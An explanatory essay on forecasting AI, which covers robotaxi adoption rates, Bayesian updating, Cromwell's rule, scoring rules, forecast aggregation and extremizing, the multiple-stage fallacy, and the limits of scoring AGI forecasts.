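The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that self-driving cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. The estimate covers only Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Waymo reported more than 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024 and more than 400,000 in February 2026. If the total number of American ride-hailing trips stayed about the same, Waymo's share had risen to roughly 0.7%.

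Part of the delay was a lack of ability, because a car that drives well in a demonstration may still fail in rare situations. Proving that it doesn't takes a very long time. About 1.2 people die in the United States for every 100 million miles that people drive. To be 95% confident that its cars are at least that safe, a company would have to drive

−ln(0.05) / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 250 million miles

without a single death. A flawless trip of a thousand miles, which would make an impressive video, reveals almost nothing about safety at this level.

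Since 2020, though, Waymo has carried members of the public in Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. Where the cars can already do this, other obstacles matter more. In 2025, the Institute asked the LEAP panel what share of ride-hailing trips in 2027 would be in self-driving cars, meaning cars that can drive without a person ready to take over, at least in certain places and conditions. The median expert forecast was 7.3%. The superforecaster Dan Mayland forecast 2.2%.

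The two forecasts correspond to different rates of growth. If the share is multiplied by g each year, then after three years it will be

0.27% × g³

which is 2.2% if g is 2 and 7.3% if g is 3. Mayland started from the doubling that he saw in Waymo's figures and in an analysis by the bank Goldman Sachs, and extended it to 17.3% in 2030. Waymo's reported rides have since grown at close to that rate. To reach 7.3% in 2027, self-driving cars would need about ten times their estimated share of early 2026.

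Mayland thought optimists were not fully considering how many cars companies would have to build, how much money this would take and how many regulators would have to agree, city by city. He compared the technology to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expects self-driving cars to take over nearly the whole market eventually, so his low forecast for 2027 does not reflect doubt about their future abilities.

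He acknowledged that growth could be faster if regulators were relaxed and Musk managed to turn large numbers of existing Teslas into robotaxis, or slower if an accident led to new restrictions. A single year without growth would reduce his figure for 2027 to about 1.1%. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, has already faced such restrictions. In October 2023 one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the next year.

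### Effects that outran the forecasts

Some effects have come faster than people expected, including the leading AI companies' revenue in 2025 and activity on GitHub. The numbers of new GitHub projects and completed pull requests grew almost linearly from 2019 to 2024. Demirer and colleagues show that both rose clearly above those trends from early 2025, so forecasts that extended the trends would have been too low.

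Computer security changed quickly too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, along with signs that AI was finding these flaws on a large scale. Nobody seems to have registered a forecast of this number, so the spike is an example of a fast effect rather than a forecasting error.

All these effects happened in software, which avoids most of the obstacles that robotaxis face. Customers can subscribe to an AI model in minutes, without a factory or a licence, and someone who finds a flaw in a program can often prove it by running the program. But the numbers measure early steps towards practical benefits. Revenue measures what customers pay rather than what they gain, and somebody still has to fix a vulnerability after it is disclosed.

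### When slow effects count against ability

Sceptics often argue that if AI were as capable as its developers claim, its effects would be obvious by now. Whether this is a good argument depends on how quickly effects would appear if the ability were real. By Bayes' rule, slow effects multiply the odds that the ability exists by

P(slow effects if AI is able) / P(slow effects if AI is not able)

Hospitals would have kept their radiologists for years even if the software had been excellent. If the probability of no job losses is 90% with excellent software and 95% with poor software, the ratio is about 0.95, and the lack of job losses is almost no evidence about the software's quality.

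Freelance work over the internet is different because clients can hire whomever they like and need no permit to hire an AI. If AI could do most of these projects well and cheaply, it should have spread quickly. If slow effects have a 30% probability when AI has this ability and a 95% probability when it doesn't, seeing them would cut the odds that it has the ability to about a third of what they were. Direct tests also show that lack of ability has been the problem here. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports results on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of them in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. Clients who did not use AI for such work were mostly right about what it could do, but a forecaster who assumed its ability would stay the same would have missed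 a sixfold improvement in nine months.

The common causes of delay therefore have different implications.

| Cause of delay | Example | Is it evidence against ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Robotaxis need approval from one place after another | Usually not, unless regulators refuse because the system fails |
| Reliability | METR's developers rejected most of the AI's suggestions | Yes |
| Capital and manufacturing | Companies have to build and pay for fleets of cars | No |
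| Reorganising work | Code waits for people to review it | Not against the ability to write code, but sometimes against broader abilities |

Economists have seen delays from reorganisation before. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The computers could already do the calculations, but He and colleagues point out that companies' large investments in them from the 1970s to the 1990s paid off only once the companies had also changed how they worked and trained people in new skills.

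The comparison with 1980s computers works less well for AGI. Those computers could not reorganise an office, but a system that matched capable people at nearly all cognitive work could review the code, decide what to release and help redesign the company around itself. If people still have to do this work because AI does it badly, that is evidence that AGI has not yet arrived, but not if they do it only because of habit, law or mistrust.

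## How to correct for one error without making the other

Forecasters have often expected too little of AI on benchmarks and too much of new technologies in everyday use. It is better to base corrections on the evidence about each question than to raise every benchmark forecast and lower every adoption forecast. The people AI Digest surveyed for 2025 set their forecast for SWE-bench Verified too high and their forecast for AI companies' revenue too low, so applying that rule would have made both forecasts worse.

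### Why not to say zero

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after someone observes evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

If P(H) is zero, the result is zero whatever E is. Someone who gives AGI a probability of zero could therefore never change their mind, even if it were built. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such probabilities **Cromwell's rule**, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule also excludes a probability of 100%, so it counts against calling AGI inevitable. Lindley made an exception for statements that logic alone settles, such as Turing's result on the halting problem.

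A tiny probability is very different from zero. Suppose a sceptic gives an advance a 1 in 1,000 chance, then sees a result that is 100 times more likely if the advance is coming than if it is not. The odds rise from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%. A second, independent result of the same strength raises it to about 91%.

Cromwell's rule doesn't specify how small a probability may be, and the penalty for going too low depends on the scoring rule. The table compares three forecasts of an unlikely event. The last two columns show the average score over many such events if one in 100 of them happens.

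| Forecast | Log score if it happens | Brier score if it happens | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.998 | 0.070 | 0.0100 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.980 | 0.056 | 0.0099 |
| 5% | 3.00 | 0.903 | 0.081 | 0.0115 |

When the event happens, a forecast of 0.1% gets a log score more than twice as bad as a forecast of 5%. The Brier scores differ by only about a tenth, so a contest that uses the Brier score penalizes forecasters little more for dismissing the event.

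*The problem with the Brier score* objects to this leniency. It points out that if an event has a true probability of 10%, a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score on average than one of 25%, although 25% seems a fair attempt and 0% a failure. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the general result that, for any event with a true probability below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

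The Brier score is still useful, because the true probability gets the best average result under both scores. The scores differ only in how they rank wrong forecasts, and Serafini and colleagues argue that this ranking should depend on the task. If people use a forecast to decide whether to sound an earthquake alarm, false certainty can lead to deaths, which favours the log score.

### Why not to raise every small probability

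The table also shows that overcorrecting can worsen a forecaster's scores. If one such event in 100 happens, a forecast of 5% does worse on average than one of 0.1% under both scores, because it receives a slightly larger penalty 99 times to avoid a much larger one once. It does better only if such events happen more than about 1.3% of the time under the log score, or 2.6% under the Brier score.

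*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) used a similar argument against giving AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years merely because nobody knows what will happen. Someone who reasons this way should also give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe, the collapse of the financial system and many other dramatic events. With 20 such events, if they are independent, the chance of at least one within ten years is

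1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

which is much too high, given how rarely such things have happened. The post put the chance of AGI by late 2028 at no more than 1% to 2%. It also relied on evidence about AI, in particular that it saw no breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo in the two years after 2016.

That forecast hasn't been settled yet. It was low, but it was above zero, so evidence can still raise it. A reader who started at 1.5%, and who thinks the progress since then is 20 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2028 as if it is not, should now estimate about 23%. The factor of 20 is only an illustration, and people will disagree about it, but they can argue about the evidence.

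Public debate gives forecasters a bad incentive, because people mostly look up old forecasts after something surprising happens. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasts only on extreme events can discredit even the best available ones. Suppose a pundit gives each of 100 advances a 30% chance, another forecaster gives each 1%, and only one happens. On that one, the pundit's log score is 1.2 (lower is better), while the other forecaster gets 4.6 and looks foolish. Over all 100, the pundit averages 0.37 and the other forecaster 0.06.

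*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the probability stated, not by what happened. A critic might then find that only 1% of the events a pundit called 30% likely came true. The same check can identify a dismissive forecaster whose "1%" events happen 10% of the time.

### Combining several models

Much of the disagreement about AI is about whether a trend will continue. A forecaster need not choose one answer. If model i gives the event a probability pᵢ, and the forecaster gives that model a weight wᵢ, the combined forecast is

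P = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose the question is whether AI will pass a difficult new test by the end of next year. The weights and probabilities below are invented.

| Model | Weight | Chance of passing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recent trend continues | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| The trend stalls | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Base rate for tests of this kind | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Combined forecast | | | 43% |

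Six months later, a new model either reaches a score halfway to the pass mark or fails to. The three models had given this interim result probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. If it happens, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the matching probability, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. They become 73%, 5% and 22%, and the forecast rises to 56%. If the interim result doesn't happen, the weights become 34%, 31% and 36%, and the forecast falls to 34%. (For simplicity, each model's own chance of a pass stays the same.)

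The forecaster thought there was a 41% chance of the good result, so the average of the two possible revisions is

0.41 × 56% + 0.59 × 34% ≈ 43%

which is the original forecast. This is true of any coherent set of probabilities. Someone who expects to raise a forecast next year should therefore raise it now, which is useful advice for people who keep finding that they have underestimated AI. It applies equally to an enthusiast who keeps postponing a date.

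Base rates usually come from history. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the forecaster Chris Adams describes starting with historical data to set a baseline, then adjusting it for current conditions, such as climate outlooks or data on air traffic. AGI has no such history. One traditional formula for events that have never happened, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a chance of

m / (n + m + 1)

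that the event happens in the next m years after n years without it. With 70 years since AI research got its name in 1956, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

But the same formula would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the field's first year, which was far too high even by the standards of 1956. A more sensible starting point would lower the 12%, perhaps by a lot. The calculation also ignores everything researchers have learned since 1956, so it deserves only part of the weight when combined with other forecasts.

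### Why the middle is not calibrated

Averaging a high forecast and a low one does not ensure calibration, which requires events to happen about as often as forecast. If one person gives AGI by 2030 a 90% chance and another gives it 2%, the average is 46%. But if they give those same probabilities to every advance, their average is 46% for every advance, however easy or hard it is.

There isn't even a unique middle. Statisticians often average forecasts on the scale of log-odds:

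logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The midpoint between 90% and 2% is 30% on the log-odds scale, while their arithmetic mean is 46%. A mixture of models differs from both averages because each model predicts something about the next result, so forecasters can adjust the models' weights when that result arrives.

Even an average of sensible forecasts can be wrong. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one toss land heads, and each correctly concludes that the next toss has a 2/3 chance of heads. If they saw the same toss, the right combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different tosses, it is 3/4, higher than either expert's forecast, because the coin has landed heads twice.

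Forecasters therefore sometimes push an average away from the middle, which they call extremizing:

logit(p̂) = (d/n) × Σ logit(pᵢ)

Here n is the number of forecasts and p̂ is the combined forecast. If d is 1, this is an ordinary average of log-odds, and a larger d moves the result further from 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system that makes forecasts, found that this kind of correction improved accuracy, mostly for forecasts between 60% and 80%.

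For rare events, though, 50% may be the wrong point to move away from. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence of rain, so the combined forecast should move up from 30%, not down towards zero.

The choice between moving a forecast away from 50% and moving it away from the base rate can matter more than the forecasts. Suppose the base rate for some AI advance is 5%, and well-informed forecasters average 20%. With d = 1.5, moving away from 50% lowers the forecast to 11%, while moving away from the base rate raises it to 35%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that the right adjustment depends on the prior and on how much information the experts share, and that it can be towards the middle instead. AI forecasters read many of the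 same papers and see the same charts, so their agreement is usually a poor reason for extra confidence.

### From ability to impact

A claim such as "by 2031, AI will prepare and file most people's tax returns" combines several predictions. AI must be able to prepare an ordinary return (A), do it reliably (R), have legal permission to file it (L), and win over most taxpayers (T). The probability of all four is

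P(A) × P(R | A) × P(L | A, R) × P(T | A, R, L)

where the bar means "given that". With invented probabilities of 95%, 80%, 50% and 40%, the result is about 15%. A forecaster who stops at the 95% is hyping the effect. A critic who reasons backwards, from the 15% to the conclusion that AI can't do taxes, is dismissing the ability.

Splitting a claim up can also make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which comes to

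0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied at most a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that the low starting estimate may have been reasonable but the estimates for the later stages were not. Anyone who had seen Trump pass four stages should have concluded that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought.

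The same thing happens with AI when one cause affects every stage. Suppose there is an even chance that the coming years will be favourable or unfavourable for AI. In favourable conditions, each of four stages has a 90% chance of success, and in unfavourable ones 30%. Each stage then has a 60% chance when considered alone. The two calculations give very different answers:

- Multiplying the separate chances gives 0.6⁴ ≈ 13%.
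- Averaging over the two sets of conditions gives (0.9⁴ + 0.3⁴) / 2 ≈ 33%.

After three successes, conditions are almost certainly favourable, and the fourth stage has an 88% chance instead of 60%. The formula is correct and the mistake is in the numbers people put into it, so Yudkowsky, whom *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes, goes too far when he concludes that people should give up this style of reasoning altogether. Forecasters should imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded, ask what they would have learned from that, and only then estimate the next stage. They should also leave out any stage that AI could bypass. For instance, AI may not need permission to file returns if accountants can sign the ones it prepares.

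Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone can make an event look likely by listing many routes to it and slightly overestimating each. If a forecaster gives each of eight routes to AGI a 10% chance of being the one that succeeds, when the true figure is 3%, the total is 80% instead of 24%. People rarely write out this sum. More often they say that there are many routes to AGI and leave the listener to estimate the total.

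### Correcting for a known bias

Suppose forecasters really do underestimate AI on some type of question. Adding a fixed number of percentage points is a poor correction, because it can push a forecast above 100%. Shifting the log-odds avoids this:

logit(p′) = logit(p) + b

A shift of b = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by four. It turns 1% into 4%, 10% into 31%, 50% into 80% and 90% into 97%. A forecast of zero stays at zero, so this method can't correct a forecast that breaks Cromwell's rule.

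Choosing b is difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists four AI outcomes to which superforecasters in 2022 gave an average probability of 9.7%. All four happened. The shift that would most improve the log score on those four questions is infinite, but it would raise every forecast to 100%. A forecaster therefore has to combine the four results with a prior opinion about how large the bias could be.

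Suppose the forecaster initially saw a 20% chance that such forecasts needed their odds multiplied by four, and an 80% chance that they needed no correction. Each of the four outcomes is roughly three times as likely if the correction is right as it is if none is needed. How far the outcomes together should raise the 20% depends on how closely the questions are related.

| How the four outcomes count | Chance that the correction is right | A new forecast of 10% becomes |
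|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any outcomes | 20% | 14% |
| As one piece of evidence | 44% | 19% |
| As four independent pieces | 96% | 30% |

Because the same advances in language models produced all four outcomes, the correct estimate is much closer to 19% than to 30%. Even 19% is nearly double the original forecast, so forecasters shouldn't ignore the evidence.

The correction should also apply only to similar questions and similar forecasters. The same people were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, where raising the odds would have made their errors larger. A forecaster who knows about the misses of 2022 has probably raised their AI forecasts already, and a reader who then multiplies those odds by four counts the same evidence twice.

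### Write down the criteria, then imagine being wrong

This arithmetic is useless if nobody can tell whether the event happened. Good resolution criteria specify the deadline, the threshold, who decides and what evidence they will use. They should also cover awkward cases, such as a company announcing a result that outsiders can't test.

Precise criteria can still measure the wrong thing. In June 2026 about 1,700 forecasters on Metaculus expected the first "weakly general AI" in June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. One of the criteria is a good score on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by a system with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Current models could easily do the mathematics, but developers train them on so much text that most models' training data probably includes more than ten of these exams. The date therefore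 depends partly on whether forecasters expect anyone to build a system that meets this condition, or how strictly they expect the judges to apply it. Quoting it as the date of AGI would also be wrong because the criteria are much weaker than most definitions of AGI.

Once the criteria are clear, a forecaster with a draft forecast of, say, 15% can run a pre-mortem like Mayland's, but in both directions. The forecaster first imagines that the event happened earlier than expected, perhaps because a company already had an unreleased model that could do it, or because progress sped up. The forecaster then imagines that the deadline passed without the event, perhaps because the benchmark scores came from contaminated tests, or because nobody thought the task was worth the cost.

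These stories are most useful when they have probabilities. If the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that progress will speed up, and that the event would then be 80% likely, the forecast can't be below

0.3 × 0.8 = 24%

so 15% is too low. In the other direction, if there is a 40% chance that no company will attempt the task, and the event would then be only 5% likely, the forecast can't be above

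0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 1 = 62%

A forecaster who imagines only one kind of failure gets only one of these limits, and will tend to correct in only one direction.

### Keep the costs out of the probability

People often raise their estimate of a disaster's probability because being unprepared would be terrible, or lower it because they fear wasting money. Both motives are reasonable, but they should affect the decision and not the forecast. Suppose a group of hospitals is considering spending $10 million to protect its computers against a new type of AI attack. An attack would cost $200 million without the protection and $20 million with it. The table shows the total costs in millions of dollars.

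| Decision | Attack | No attack | Expected cost at 3% | Expected cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 30 | 10 | 10.6 | 12 |
| Do not prepare | 200 | 0 | 6 | 20 |

Preparing is cheaper on average if the chance of an attack is above 10/180, or about 5.6%. Suppose an adviser believes the chance is 3% but reports 10% because an attack would be so harmful. The hospitals will then prepare, although at 3% preparing costs more on average than not preparing. The adviser has counted the harm twice, because the $200 million already includes it.

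The adviser may be right that $200 million is too low, for instance because it leaves out patient deaths. In that case, the adviser should change the cost estimate and leave the probability at 3%. If the loss without protection is really $500 million, not preparing has an expected cost of $15 million even at 3%, and the hospitals should prepare. The probability is still an honest estimate that others, such as an insurer setting a premium, can use for their own decisions.

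Sarma and colleagues describe the same dispute about AGI. Those who want to prepare for an early arrival point out that being caught without safeguards could be disastrous, while testing facilities and trained staff would be useful even if AGI came late. Critics reply that premature regulation favours large companies, holds back defensive uses of AI and prevents an unknowable amount of research. They add that the threat of a catastrophe could justify almost any amount of spending. Both sides can make these arguments even if they assign the same probability to an early arrival.

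Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing measures that are useful under many timelines, and using suitable evidence to decide when to take the others. Governments should act on security when a dangerous ability first exists, but they can wait for measured effects on jobs before helping workers, provided they have built the necessary programmes in advance. Sarma and colleagues also advise security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. This is a sensible planning rule, but it becomes hype if someone later quotes the planning date as a forecast.

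A probability alone may not be enough for the decision either. Sarma and colleagues note that officials can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether anything they do would change it. They would learn more from two forecasts of the event, one under each policy.

### Nobody has ever scored an AGI forecast

The main objection to all these methods is that they may not work for AGI. Sarma and colleagues argue that nobody can measure how well anyone forecasts AGI, because it has not arrived. A forecaster who is well calibrated on whether an AI system will score above 90% on a given test next year may be badly calibrated on when machines will match people's general abilities. AI researchers know the technology and superforecasters know how to forecast, but there is no evidence about which kind of knowledge matters more here. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions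 was almost unrelated to their views of long-term risks.

Even the arrival of AGI won't show whether anyone was calibrated, because calibration can't be judged from a single event. Forecasts may also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Similarly, forecasts of early AGI attract money that may bring it closer, so they may help cause the outcome they predict.

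The objection is correct, and it rules out some common claims. Nobody can say they are "well calibrated about AGI", and a good record on benchmarks doesn't entitle anyone to be believed about 2040. But it doesn't make every AGI forecast equally good. A forecast can still contradict itself, assign a probability of zero without proof, or rely on a model that has already failed.

Sarma and colleagues recommend regular forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of who does well. A tournament run for American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015 showed that such records can be used to identify people and methods that are much better than average. The objection is that this skill may not extend to AGI. But milestones can also be used to test the models behind an AGI forecast.

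Suppose model A gives AGI a 70% chance by 2035 and a certain milestone an 80% chance next year, while model B gives them 10% and 40%. A forecaster who trusts both equally should put AGI by 2035 at 40%. If the milestone happens, A's weight rises to two thirds and the forecast to 50%. If it doesn't, A's weight falls to a quarter and the forecast to 25%. But even if every milestone result favors A, the forecast can't rise above A's 70%, and no result before AGI can fully test that number. A careful forecaster would therefore publish the models and weights along with the final probability, so that others can see which parts have a track record.

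The milestones must also be ones for which the models make different predictions. A reader who replied to *Thoughts on short timelines* thought there was at least a 20% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2030. He offered to bet that AI would soon do high school mathematics and write news articles that readers couldn't tell from a journalist's. Another reader, who expected AGI much later, answered that he didn't necessarily disagree with those predictions. He thought the hardest part would be coordinating many separate skills, as a company executive does, and the proposed bets didn't test that. AI has since become very good at mathematics and writing, but this does little to settle their disagreement, because both readers could accept those predictions. The second reader did name a result that would have impressed him, an AI that learned Atari video games in about as many attempts as a person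 needs. Naming such a result in advance makes it harder to reinterpret the outcome later.
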